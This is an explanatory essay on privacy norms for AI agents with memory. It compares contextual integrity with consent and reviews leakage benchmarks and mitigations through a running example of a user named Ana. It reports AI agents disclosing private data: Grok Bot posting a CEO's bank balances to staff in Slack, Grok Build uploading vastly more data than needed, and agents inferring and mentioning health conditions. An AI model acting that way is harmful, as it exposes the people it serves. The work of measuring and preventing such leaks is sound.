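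CIMemories came out later, and much of the criticism seems to apply to it too. It asked each character which fact it "would not want to share", which is a question about preferences. Its tasks give a recipient and a purpose but don't specify whether the recipient will keep the information confidential. This could make some labels wrong. The tasks include reporting to a probation officer and settling a discrepancy with the tax authority, where people may badly want to leave out facts that the recipient is entitled to know. If all three characters left out such a fact, an honest message that included it would count as a violation.

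The objection matters much less for the most obvious leaks. A full analysis of the loan application would still show that the bank has no use for the applicant's weight. So these tests are good evidence that models make obvious mistakes, but a low violation rate is much weaker evidence that a model understands the norms of banking or medicine.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that the earlier work is still useful and mainly want its authors to claim less for it. The best defence of the tests is that no panel of experts could deliberate over thousands of facts for every profile. The newer PrivaCI-Bench takes its labels from court decisions, which gives them more authority but still treats law as the norm. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) agrees with the critics and adds that users' stated preferences may miss the collective interest in privacy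 that the theory is meant to protect.

### Can a model learn to hold back?

Never storing Ana's diagnosis, which is Claude's default, is the surest way to keep it out of her application, but then the agent can't leave room for therapy in her week. Other remedies store the diagnosis and try to improve how the model uses it.

#### Better instructions

Asking a model to be discreet is easy, but the results are mixed. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 instructions of varying strictness, the strictest of which told it to include the absolute minimum and put privacy above everything else. The instructions reduced both violations and completeness.

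Goel and Gurevych had more success with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. One of their prompts makes the agent write down who the recipient is and what is appropriate for that recipient before it drafts anything. With this prompt, average leakage in the tasks the agents attempted fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of tasks in which they included everything the recipient needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A blunter prompt, which told agents to read only the fields the task required, cut leakage to 19.0% and also did well on usefulness, so these results are weak evidence that thinking about the recipient works better than simply trying to say less. The newer models and different tasks may explain part of the contrast with GPT-5.

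On PersistBench, telling models to ignore memories by default also suppressed the helpful ones. An automated method that rewrote the instructions based on examples of failure achieved a better balance. The resulting prompt instructs the model to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant, and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

#### Checking each flow

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which turns the theory into a procedure. Before the agent sends anything, the model lists each information flow in the task with all five parts, decides whether to allow or withhold it, and gives a reason. A company or user can add rules, such as keeping phone numbers private. For Ana's application, the model would have to write that her agent is about to send her diagnosis to an employer considering hiring her, which makes the mistake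 hard to miss.

On PrivacyLens, this reduced GPT-4o's leakage from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%. It helped less on more complicated work. In live tests with OpenAI's o3, leakage fell from 24.3% to 6.7% when the agent used two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% when it used three.

#### Training

Guangchen Lan and colleagues tried to get the model itself to judge what to share. They first prompted it to reason about which facts the task needed and which to withhold. Then they added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. An answer scored well if it completed the task with appropriate facts and lost marks if it disclosed inappropriate ones.

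The results on PrivacyLens varied by model:

| Model | Leakage at first | With the reasoning prompt | After training | Helpfulness out of 3 (at first, prompt, training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78, 1.17, 1.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99, 2.13, 2.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37, 2.27, 2.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05, 1.29, 1.18 |

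The benefit of adding training was clearest in Mistral. The prompt alone made it leak less but also made it unhelpful, and training restored its helpfulness while keeping most of the privacy gain. Both Qwen models leaked about a third less after training. Llama did not improve, perhaps because its leakage and helpfulness were both low to begin with.

Memory is a harder test for this training. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested the training on CIMemories with a small Qwen-3 model, and the violation rate after 48 tasks was about 21%, compared with 26% for the untrained model. The paper's own method, which trains a model on its own outputs, kept the rate below 5%. This suggests that models can learn much of this judgement.

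*Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that seemingly harmless further training, such as training a model to be more helpful, can make it worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones. In its example, a model brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that adapts a model that handles memories well would therefore need to test it again.

#### Arranging the memory

In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the layout of the model's memories, grouping them under headings such as Health, Employment and Schedule instead of putting them in one long list. The best version, which could add new headings when a memory didn't fit, reduced PersistBench leakage between areas of life by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models. Failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, from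 23.3% to 20.7%, but flattery barely changed.

This gain is modest, but the change is trivial and compares well with the usual alternative of showing the model only notes whose embeddings are close to the request. When Hannoon and colleagues set a similarity threshold of 0.5, leakage fell from 56.2% to 24.4%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 23.3% to 71.3%.

An explicit rule about what the model may recall seems to filter memories better than retrieval alone. Goel and colleagues ran tasks from Lan's team on several memory systems. When the model had everything in its context, it revealed 50.8% of the facts it should have withheld, and 94.7% of its answers were helpful. With a system that retrieved selected notes, it revealed 35.3% of those facts, and 74.9% of its answers were helpful. Adding a recall policy, under which a second model screens each retrieved note, cut leakage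 to 16.7%, while helpful answers fell only to 70.1%. Software can apply similar checks outside the model when an agent deals with other agents.

Headings and filters work best on notes that clearly belong to one part of life. A note such as "Keep Thursdays at four free for Dr Ruiz" belongs under both Health and Schedule. If the system files it under Health, the agent may overlook it when planning Ana's week. If the system files it under Schedule, the agent will also see it when a prospective employer asks when she could come for an interview. The model should then use only part of the note, replying that she is busy on Thursday at four without saying who she is seeing.

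## What may an agent pass on to other people and other agents?

Ana could read a reply about her Thursdays before it went to an employer. If she hands her agent a whole task, it will send messages she never sees. Suppose she is speaking at a conference in Lisbon. She tells the agent to fly her out on Friday, not too early, find a quiet hotel and let her team know when she's away. That one instruction sets off a chain of flows:

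| Sender | Recipient | What passes | Whom the recipient works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her agent | The request | Ana, through the company that runs the agent |
| The agent's memory | The model writing the messages | "Mornings are hard", her passport number, her budget | Ana, through the same company |
| Her agent | The airline's agent | Route and date, then her name, payment and passport details | The airline |
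| The airline's agent | A payment company, border authorities | Her card or passport details | Themselves |
| Her agent | The hotel's agent | Her dates and a request for a quiet room | The hotel |
| Her agent | Her team's Slack channel | The days she's away | Her employer |

The information in every row is about Ana, but she sends it only in the first. Each recipient can then become the next sender, and most recipients don't work for her.

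### What the airline needs, and what it may keep

The airline's agent needs a route and a date to list flights. To issue a ticket, it needs Ana's name, her payment and, for a flight abroad, usually her passport details. Ana's own agent doesn't need to share that she avoids mornings, because it can request every flight on Friday and drop the early ones.

This matters because the airline's agent is trying to sell Ana a ticket. If it learns that she won't take the 7.10, it has a reason to hold out for a higher fare on the 11.40. It can also ask questions that a booking form wouldn't, such as why she wants to avoid the early flight. Ana's agent may simply answer if it has "mornings are hard" in its context.

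Both standards allow the agent to share the name, payment and passport details. Both can also rule out sharing her diagnosis, although a loosely worded consent to "sharing with travel partners" would allow it.

Consent and contextual integrity differ more over Ana's dislike of mornings. Under consent, a notice that lets the agent share whatever helps complete a task would allow it to mention this. Applying contextual integrity would mean finding an older practice to compare. The closest is probably that of a human travel agent, who would ask an airline for afternoon seats without explaining why and certainly wouldn't reveal how much the client would pay. By that comparison, Ana's agent should not disclose her reasons or her budget.

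After the trip, the airline has good reasons to keep the ticket record for a while, for refunds, accounts and any legal duties. But if its agent also has persistent memory, it might store a note from the booking conversation that Ana avoids mornings and accepts the first price. Under notice-and-consent, whether this is acceptable depends on the airline's own privacy notice, which may have been read only by Ana's agent. Under contextual integrity, she gave the information to make one booking, so the airline's agent should drop what it doesn't need for the ticket, and using the note to set her next fare would be a new flow that needs its own justification. She might be glad if the airline remembered a nut allergy, but it could ask her. Ana would still have to get the airline to delete any note it had already stored, so it's safer never to send the information.

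### Sharing more than the task needs

A simple test for an agent that deals with outsiders is whether it shares anything the task didn't require. Zharmagambetov and colleagues built AgentDAM in 2025 to test this for agents that browse websites. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentDAM as treating privacy as data minimisation, meaning that an agent should share only what is strictly necessary.

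Real products can send far more data than a task needs. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports a test in which the coding agent Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much as necessary.

The benchmark consortium MLCommons has also adopted data minimisation as a goal. The first draft of its taxonomy, published on 1 October 2026, sorts the ways agents can mishandle personal information into 25 risks across five domains and includes a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the harm (Rijo, 2026, *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*). MLCommons argues that agents can compromise privacy through the tools they use even when their answers on screen are harmless. The draft is open for comment and doesn't yet measure how well any product protects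 privacy, but MLCommons hopes to turn it into benchmarks in 2027.

It is easier to check whether a task needs a piece of information than to judge whether sharing it is appropriate, but a necessity test can give the wrong answer. Ana would like the airline to have her seat preference, though no booking strictly requires it. The airline needs her passport number, but that doesn't settle whether the airline may pass it to a hotel chain. A necessity test also helps little when several people use the same agent, because one of them may need a fact that the others shouldn't learn.

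### When colleagues share an agent

In October 2026, an agent called Grok Bot posted chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending in his company's Slack chat, where his staff could read them. This happened after several agents shared one cloud computer, according to *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026). Mac was mortified, according to *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026).

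Ancell remarks that he should have read the fine print. Notice-and-consent leads to roughly the same conclusion, because he connected the bot to his bank account himself. But letting an agent read an account is different from letting it show the balance to employees. Under contextual integrity, the mistake is easy to identify, because the information went to the wrong recipient.

Products are moving towards more sharing of this kind. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), published a month after the incident, describes bots that a team can use in Slack or Microsoft Teams and that learn from everyone they work with. A team can limit a bot to particular people or groups, but each of those people may have told it things the others shouldn't hear. When the beta launched, the company had not published documentation on how the bot stores and deletes long-term memory, or on its action logs,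 according to eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer*.

#### How PiSAs works

The benchmark PiSAs (Privacy in Shared Agentic Systems) measures leaks between people who share a system. It first appeared in July 2026, and Gupta and colleagues have since tested it on models from as late as September. It has 265 scenarios in nine families of tasks, from assigning software work to discharging hospital patients. In each scenario, one team member has to produce a result, and the others may hold relevant facts. Everyone cooperates, and every task can be solved correctly without revealing anything improper.

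Each family has a written policy that determines the right answer. In the hospital family, a patient who isn't yet stable stays in the hospital, so if the doctor reports that the patient is unstable, no other fact is needed. If the patient is stable, the decision also depends on the physiotherapist's report on walking and the social worker's report on support at home. For example, a stable patient who needs help walking but has support at home goes home with health services.

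Every fact carries two labels. One records whether the task should use it, and the other lists which members of the team may know it. This allows two measures:

appropriateness violation rate = inappropriate facts the agents pass on or use ÷ all inappropriate facts

visibility violation rate = hidden facts that reach someone who shouldn't have them ÷ all facts hidden from someone

Information can be used appropriately and still reach someone who shouldn't see it. If Ana's personnel department needs to know about a medical appointment to approve her leave, using that information is appropriate, but it would still be a visibility violation if her colleague Ben learned of the appointment.

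Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a violation if it happened in any run. They compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent sees everything. In the centralised one, each person has an agent that sees only that person's information, and all messages go through a coordinator. In the decentralised one, the personal agents write to each other directly. These are the averages across eight models, with strict privacy instructions and no memory:

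| Arrangement | Appropriateness violations | Visibility violations | Needed facts gathered | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.8% | 100% by definition | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Centralised | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| Decentralised | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

Dividing up the information reduces leaks, but largely because the agents share less of everything. How far correct results fall depends heavily on the model. When Claude Fable 5.1 went from the single-agent arrangement to the decentralised one, its appropriateness violations fell from 40.3% to 11.4% and its correct results fell only from 83.3% to 71.1%, while GPT-6 Astra's correct results fell from 76.3% to 41.9%. Kimi-K2.5, however, committed more appropriateness violations with a coordinator than as a single agent.

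No arrangement came close to being reliable, with between 80% and 100% of runs failing in some way. These rates include runs where the agents only missed a fact they needed. They also count facts that an agent gathered and then ignored, so the final reader would see fewer leaks than the rates suggest. Some labels are also debatable. When Gupta and colleagues had IT specialists check the labels for the IT tasks, the specialists agreed with 86.5% of the appropriateness labels and 80.6% of the visibility labels.

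#### Memory moves the leaks

PiSAs has three memory settings. With private memory, each agent has a store that only it can read and write. With shared memory, all agents use one store. Hybrid memory gives each agent both, so the model has to choose where to store each fact.

In the decentralised arrangement with GPT-5.6 Sol, hybrid memory helped the agents gather 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed, depending on how strict the privacy instructions were. It also reduced the share of inappropriate facts in messages between agents, from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strictest instructions.

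But this happened because the agents looked things up instead of asking each other, and the leaks moved into the memory. Total visibility violations rose from 15–28% without memory to 36–50% with it. For example, Ana's agent might save "Ana is at therapy on Thursday at four" to the shared store so that the others can plan around it. Ben's agent can then read why she's away, even though Ana's agent sent Ben nothing. Violations stayed high in the other memory settings too. Private memory isn't automatically safe, because an agent can save something its own user was never supposed to know.

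In AgentLeak, a 2026 benchmark of systems in which several agents work for one user, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that messages between agents leaked information more often than the final outputs did. Someone who checked only the outputs would therefore miss much of the leakage.

PiSAs probably understates the risk of memory in one respect. Its memory lasts for a single run, so it can't measure whether facts resurface in a different task months later, as CIMemories does. No one in PiSAs has a reason to pry either, so its rates may be a poor guide to what happens when an airline's agent profits from knowing more. Other benchmarks come closer to that case. MAGPIE, for example, has 200 negotiations that people can't complete without giving up some private information.

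#### Leaks that look relevant

The most useful result in PiSAs is that the share of facts revealed varied widely with the type of fact. Working as a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 42.9% of those that seemed relevant to the decision and shouldn't have affected it. It also revealed 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact that the task did need.

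An agent telling Ana's team when she's away would almost certainly leave out her gluten allergy. It is much more likely to mention that she has therapy on Thursday at four, even though the team needs to know only the time.

Leaks fell substantially when Gupta and colleagues gave the model a clean version of each fact it needed and marked the private ones. They point out that this method assumes somebody has already worked out what is appropriate to share.

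They also tried tools designed for contextual integrity. PrivacyChecker, which requires a model to list and judge each flow, reduced appropriateness violations to about 6%, compared with 24.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its own. But the share of needed facts that got through fell from 97.0% to 77.9%. Another filter, Privasis, leaked about as little and lost slightly more of the needed facts. A small model trained for contextual integrity did much worse than the general models, with a violation rate of 76.2%. Checking what a capable model passes on seems to work better than replacing it with a small specialized model.

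### Filtering memory by audience

A model can't leak a stored fact that it never receives. In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) therefore proposes a filter between the memory and the model.

1. When someone tells the agent something, the software saves it with a list of everyone in that conversation, which is its audience.
2. Before the model writes a new message, the software checks the channel's records to see who will be able to read it.
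3. If the records are missing or contradict each other, the software assumes that anyone might be reading.
4. It gives the model a stored fact only if every current reader belonged to the original audience.

The filter allows a fact *F* into a conversation *C* when everyone who can see the conversation, V(*C*), is in the fact's audience, Aud(*F*). In symbols, V(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*F*).

Suppose Ana privately told her agent about her depression, and discussed the Lisbon talk with the agent and Ben. When all three chat again, the agent can recall the talk but not the depression. If Chloe joins, the filter holds back both. When Ana is alone with the agent, it can use everything. Labelling each note with a user's name wouldn't separate the two, because both come from conversations with Ana.

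The filter also limits what an attacker can do. If someone plants a false note in a group chat, the note can reappear only among people who were in that group, though it may still mislead them.

In Liu's test, no forbidden fact reached the model in any of 79 invented scenarios, and in all 16 cases with unclear records the software allowed only public information. As Liu explains, this follows from how the rule works, so the test confirms that the software applied the rule correctly, but not how well such an agent would work for people. The rule also depends on the channel identifying its participants correctly.

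This approach blocks too much. If Ana tells Ben and Chloe separately that she's flying on Friday, the agent can't mention it when all three are talking together, even though Ben and Chloe both know. Liu accepts this because working out who already knows something would require interpreting what people said, which could introduce new errors. If a summary mixes facts from different audiences, the software also withholds it from everyone but the owner.

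The rule causes a more serious problem with the booking. Ana gave her agent her passport number in private, so the airline's agent wasn't in the audience. Because the rule treats people and agents alike, it would stop her agent from mentioning either the passport number or the depression to the airline's agent. Somebody has to make an exception for the passport number, which requires knowing what airlines need.

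The rule can also allow too much. When Ana asks for help with a job application, she and the agent are the only ones in the conversation, so the filter lets the model see that she has depression. The model can then mention it in a letter to an employer, because the filter checks who is in the chat but not who will receive the finished document. Liu does not claim that the filter makes an agent's actions safe.

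For the same reason, the filter might not have saved Mac from embarrassment. It would have kept his balances out of a prompt for the Slack channel if they had been in the agent's memory from a private chat, but it would not have covered an agent that read them directly from the bank and then posted them.

### A gate in front of the documents

Privacy Conductor, designed by Thornton and colleagues, uses more parts of an information flow. It enforces a policy that a responsible person or institution has written in advance, rather than relying on who was present.

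Suppose a nurse at Ana's clinic asks the clinic's assistant for Ana's latest test results. The software finds documents that might match but passes only their reference numbers to a gate, which is ordinary code with no language model in it. The gate checks whether "nurse" is a valid role in the medical setting and whether the document's label allows nurses to read it. If the document contains personal details, the gate also checks whether the clinic has assigned this nurse to Ana. If every check passes, the software fetches the document and gives it to the model; otherwise, the gate refuses.

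The label identifies the subject and the type of information, the nurse is the recipient, and the document store is always the sender. The gate doesn't check the transmission principle separately, so the policy's author has to build it into the rules on roles and assignments.

Thornton and colleagues tested the gate with 24 invented people and 105 documents, which makes 2,520 possible requests. It allowed 259 and refused 2,261, exactly as the policy required. Like Liu's result, this mainly confirms that the code follows its rules.

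When language models wrote the labels, the gate released between 9 and 64 documents it should have refused, and refused between 26 and 100 it should have released, across seven versions of the test. The models correctly rated the sensitivity of 78% to 86% of documents. They did worse at listing who may read each one, and the least accurate model got the whole list right for only 23% of documents.

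That model, GPT-5.4, also made the fewest improper disclosures, but its labels blocked 100 of the 259 legitimate requests. When a model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 decisions changed. A majority vote of the five attempts didn't solve this. For Claude Sonnet 5, the vote led to 66 improper disclosures, more than any single attempt.

One person wrote the correct labels, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. But that can't explain why a model's answers are inconsistent with each other. Thornton and colleagues argue that a document's contents show what it is about but don't determine who may read it. Two clinics with identical records could have good reasons to give access to different staff.

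Asking a model to judge each disclosure directly was also risky. On 214 cases that courts had decided under the health privacy law HIPAA, the most accurate model was right 87.8% of the time but allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits.

Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model could draft the descriptive parts of each label and a responsible person could approve the list of readers, although they haven't tested this. A clinic can pay someone to approve the lists, but Ana has no privacy officer. She would have to either trust a model to write the rules for hundreds of notes or approve them herself, which is much like the burden that makes consent fail.

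### What a fixed rule can't judge

The gate doesn't take the wording of a request into account, so nobody can get an exception by phrasing a request persuasively. It therefore also can't consider the purpose of the request. A nurse the clinic has assigned to Ana gets her record whether the nurse is preparing for an appointment or just curious.

Fixed rules are also poorly suited to sharing only part of a record. Privacy Conductor labels whole documents, so a record that contains both a diagnosis and a billing code is available in full or not at all. Ana's team should have only half of her one-sentence note about Thursdays. Software could store the two halves separately, but something has to decide where to divide the note, and PiSAs shows that models often get this wrong.

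It seems sensible to divide the work between a fixed rule, the model and Ana. The rule could keep Ana's health notes from her employer and her team, however relevant the notes seem. The model could word the remaining information, and Ana could approve anything outside the rules. But if she has a panic attack on the plane, the crew may need to know about her condition, and she may be unable to answer a permission request. Before she leaves, she could tell the agent what the crew may learn if she asks for help.

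## How should facts that an agent infers be judged?

So far, Ana has told her agent about her depression herself. Suppose she never does. In March she asks the agent to note an appointment on 14 May. In April she pastes in the code she used to book it, CP-7. Later, while she is looking for a physiotherapist, the agent reads a local clinic's public directory, which lists CP-7 as the clinic's treatment programme for depression. The appointment is only a date, the code means nothing by itself, and the directory isn't about Ana. Together they reveal that she is in treatment for depression, and where and when. If she then asks what to pack for the 14th, the agent might suggest a notebook "for your depression programme".

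*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, the October 2026 paper that introduced the MemJoin benchmark, uses nearly the same example. It calls the risk cross-session inference, which means combining sessions to work out a sensitive fact that none of them contains.

Consent is hard to apply in this case. When Ana mentioned the date, neither she nor the company could know what it would later reveal. Nobody needs her permission to read a public directory. A broad permission to "draw conclusions from what you share" would cover this inference, but also every other one, so it is hardly specific. The agent also can't ask her permission before concluding that she has depression, because it would have to reach that conclusion to know what to ask.

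A supporter of consent could reply that the agent should at least ask before saving the conclusion. Asking would help Ana, the only person who would see the question, but it would not help her sister if the clues pointed to the sister. Filtering memory by topic might not help either, because none of the three notes mentions Ana's health.

### When other people's consent is enough

Telling the agent less may not protect Ana, as Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) explain in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. The American retailer Target wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. A few had effectively told it by joining its baby shower registry. Analysts worked out what was distinctive about these women's shopping and looked for the same purchases in other customers' records. Target could then make a good guess about which other customers were pregnant, even though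 those women had told it nothing.

Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who disclose something make the choice for everyone who resembles them. The more closely those few represent the whole population, the less anyone gains by refusing to disclose. An AI company could infer which other users may be depressed by comparing their calendars and the hours they keep with those of users who talk openly about depression. It might not need that comparison, since language models have already learned a great deal about how depressed people behave from the text they trained on.

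This argument concerns patterns across many people. In the booking example, the clues all come from Ana's own chats and one public page, so the problem is closer to Solove's point that people weigh disclosures one at a time. But in both situations, the agent can infer Ana's diagnosis even if she never mentions it.

Ana could also refuse to share her calendar, but she would lose the planning help she wanted, and she would have to know which harmless facts reveal private ones. Few people would guess, for example, that buying premium birdseed goes with being creditworthy, a correlation that Nissenbaum (2019) mentions in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*.

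Barocas and Nissenbaum would still keep consent, but only as one safeguard among several, as it is in medicine.

### Is an inference a flow?

Contextual integrity is a theory for judging information flows, but nothing seems to pass from one party to another when the agent infers a diagnosis by combining three notes. The theory may not apply, because the agent has only found a new use for information it already had. Or the diagnosis may be a new type of information, which the agent and the company behind it have received even though nobody sent it.

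Nissenbaum's 2019 article supports the second reading. It compares data to a food chain, in which simple facts such as purchases feed more revealing ones such as a pregnancy. Companies often act as if the norms for the simple facts also govern what someone infers from them. They reason that customers hand over data in return for a service, that the company may then trade and combine this data like other property, and that inferring something from data it already holds is no further intrusion. By this logic, Target could treat its inference that a customer is pregnant like its record that she bought vitamins.

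Nissenbaum rejects this logic. If the norm is that a social network learns someone's sexual orientation only when they choose to post it, the network still breaks the norm by working it out from their list of friends. Similarly, a fitness app may properly have data on a user's weight and habits that may predict heart disease. But people expect strict confidentiality for a heart condition, and that expectation still applies when the app infers the condition.

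So Ana's agent may be entitled to the date and the code but not to the diagnosis. The closest human comparison is perhaps a secretary who keeps someone's diary. A good secretary will sometimes guess what a regular appointment is for, then keep the afternoon free and say nothing. People probably wouldn't object to the guess itself, but they would object if the secretary mentioned it or acted on it in an unrelated matter.

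This suggests that norms about use also matter. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use to the five parts of a flow. By 2019 Nissenbaum was increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can avoid limits on sharing by buying the company that holds the data. If use were added, a norm could allow the agent to use its guess to protect Ana's Thursdays but not to choose which jobs to show her.

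#### Protecting the clues

The norms for a conclusion can also extend to the facts that reveal it. Nissenbaum compares this to fertiliser, which people in the United States could buy freely until bombers used it. In 2011, the government proposed requiring anyone who bought more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate to register. Americans also wanted tighter limits on who could see their social security numbers once it was clear that criminals used them for identity fraud. By the same reasoning, an agent should treat a booking code from a clinic more like a diagnosis.

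There has to be a limit to this, because an agent that treated every fact as a possible diagnosis would be useless. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, address the worry that AI can infer "everything from everything", which, if literally true, would leave little point in having different norms for different types of information. But Ana's code reveals her depression only to someone who also has the directory, and software can keep the two apart.

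The agent could also act on an inference without naming it. Data brokers sort people into invented groups such as "rural everlasting", for older, less educated rural people with little money. Nissenbaum sees no sharp line between such labels and ordinary ones like heart disease, since both lead companies to treat people differently. If Ana's agent saved the note "low energy, avoid demanding suggestions", a filter for health topics would probably miss it, and the note could still narrow the range of jobs and trips the agent offers her.

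Contextual integrity is hardest to apply to what Nissenbaum calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks, sensor readings and GPS coordinates. People have norms about who may know that they are in hospital, but not about who may know a pair of coordinates. The time stamp on a message Ana sends at four in the morning is a primitive, and so, arguably, is an embedding of one of her notes. The designer of a system may not know what someone will later be able to derive from such data. Nissenbaum doesn't claim to have a full solution, but argues that companies should let others inspect how they derive revealing facts from raw data, and should have to show that the results do no harm.

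### The case for free inference

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues for an "Inference Principle", under which anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this means his kidneys don't work properly. Tom infers that they don't. He obtained both the remark and his medical knowledge legitimately, so it is hard to see how he could have wronged Smith.

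The philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson disagree. They imagine Annabel, an actress who publishes her DNA to encourage people to donate theirs to research. She doesn't know that it reveals a rare disorder she wants to keep secret. A researcher notices and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think this violates her privacy, because she never intended to make the disorder public. They accept that, on their view, Sherlock Holmes would infringe her privacy merely by trying to deduce the disorder from her stories at a party.

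Mainz finds the view that an inference can violate someone's rights too demanding. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck nearly always vote Republican, and his neighbour Jones wants to keep his politics private. If inferring Jones's politics could violate Jones's rights, Tim would have to cover his ears whenever Jones started talking about his truck.

That argument is good for neighbours but weaker for companies. Tim can't help drawing the conclusion, but a company can decide which notes its software gives a model and whether to save what the model concludes. Mainz also concedes that if Tom had asked about the dialysis knowing what the answer would reveal, and knowing that Smith didn't know, he might have obtained the information by deception, and the principle would not protect him. This concession could matter a great deal for agents, because a company that collects calendars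 and message times usually knows far better than its users what this data reveals.

Even if Mainz is right, the principle does not justify telling Ana's employer about her diagnosis. By sharing the date and the code, she has at most given up her claim to keep the diagnosis from her agent.

### Making the company justify the inference

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose a legal remedy. European data protection law gives people rights to see, correct and delete their personal data, but these rights are weaker for data that a company infers about a person than for data the person provides. The European Court of Justice has mostly treated the law as a check on the data that goes into a decision and left the quality of the decision to other laws. Wachter and Mittelstadt therefore call inferences "economy class" personal data.

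Their new right would cover "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades someone's privacy or could damage their reputation, or if it is hard to verify and a company uses it for an important decision. Before making such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the company's purpose;
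3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

Reliability needs a separate check because even a system that is right about 90% of users can be wrong about most of the people it flags. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 users have depression, and a system tries to identify them from late-night messages and regular appointments. It is right about 90% of the people in each group, so it correctly flags 45 users with depression and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 people it flags, or 32%, have depression. An agent that saved these results as facts would be wrong about roughly two-thirds of the people it labelled.

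People could also challenge an inference after the company makes it. If a company wrongly infers that Jessie owns a home, she can prove otherwise and expect a correction. If it predicts that Jade will default on a loan within five years, nobody can prove the prediction wrong today. Jade could still argue that the data was irrelevant or incomplete, but the company would not have to change it​s prediction.

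The company would have to justify its inference even if Ana had agreed to it, so this right goes beyond consent. It also gives less weight to custom than contextual integrity does. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms, while Wachter and Mittelstadt warn that something can become normal without being justified. Giving custom less weight would be useful if people got used to assistants that guess at their health.

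A German law on credit scoring, in force from 2010 and since replaced, is a partial precedent. It required scientifically sound methods and did not let lenders base a prediction on someone's address alone. But companies would probably resist explaining their methods, and Wachter and Mittelstadt expect trade secrets and intellectual property to be obstacles.

The proposal suits a bank building a model to predict loan defaults better than it suits an agent. Nobody at the company behind Ana's assistant decided that it should look for depression; the model inferred it from three notes it had been given. The company could justify broad kinds of inference in advance, for instance by letting the agent infer dietary needs but not illnesses. Ana could challenge a conclusion that appeared in her list of memories, but she would probably never learn of one that the model reached while writing a reply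 and didn't mention.

### How often do agents put the clues together?

MemJoin tests how often an agent mentions such a conclusion. Each of its 288 invented cases links a person to something sensitive, at a particular place and date. The researchers spread the clues to this link over four or five sessions, and three language models checked every case. In each one, no model could establish the link from any single session, at least two could recover it from the full history, and none could recover all of it once the researchers broke one of the connections between sessions.

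The agent then gets an ordinary task that doesn't require the secret. In one case, the user is paying off rent arrears through a scheme at a neighbourhood centre and wants to tell a letting desk that a payment date has changed. The message doesn't need to mention the scheme.

Six memory systems each stored the sessions in order and retrieved up to five notes for the task. In the main test, one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the replies and was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. It attempted each task three times. A case counted as a disclosure only if at least two of the three replies linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

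| What the model received | Cases disclosed | Runs in which all three facts reached the model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from A-Mem | 13.9% | 100% | 20.1% |
| Notes from MemGPT | 11.1% | 100% | 18.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 9.4% | 64.8% | 14.6% |
| Notes from SimpleMem | 9.4% | 81.5% | 14.2% |
| Notes from MemoryBank | 8.7% | 98.4% | 14.6% |
| Notes from LangMem | 5.9% | 60.2% | 13.5% |
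| The full history | 22.9% | 100% | 18.1% |
| No history | 0% | 0% | 12.8% |

The zero in the last row shows that the model wasn't guessing the secrets from the tasks. The model disclosed secrets in fewer cases with each of the six memory systems than with the full history, partly because the systems forgot things. LangMem led to the fewest disclosures, but it often failed to give the model all three facts. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though, because A-Mem and MemGPT always delivered the facts and still led to far fewer disclosures than the full history. Memory also created some disclosures, since 15 of the 40 cases disclosed with A-Mem were not disclosed when the model read the full history.

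#### Removing the links

In the most interesting test, the researchers kept the sensitive facts but broke links between the notes by replacing names and codes that appeared in several notes with a different label each time. In Ana's case, the directory would still mention a depression programme and her calendar would still show 14 May, but the code in her booking would no longer match the one in the directory.

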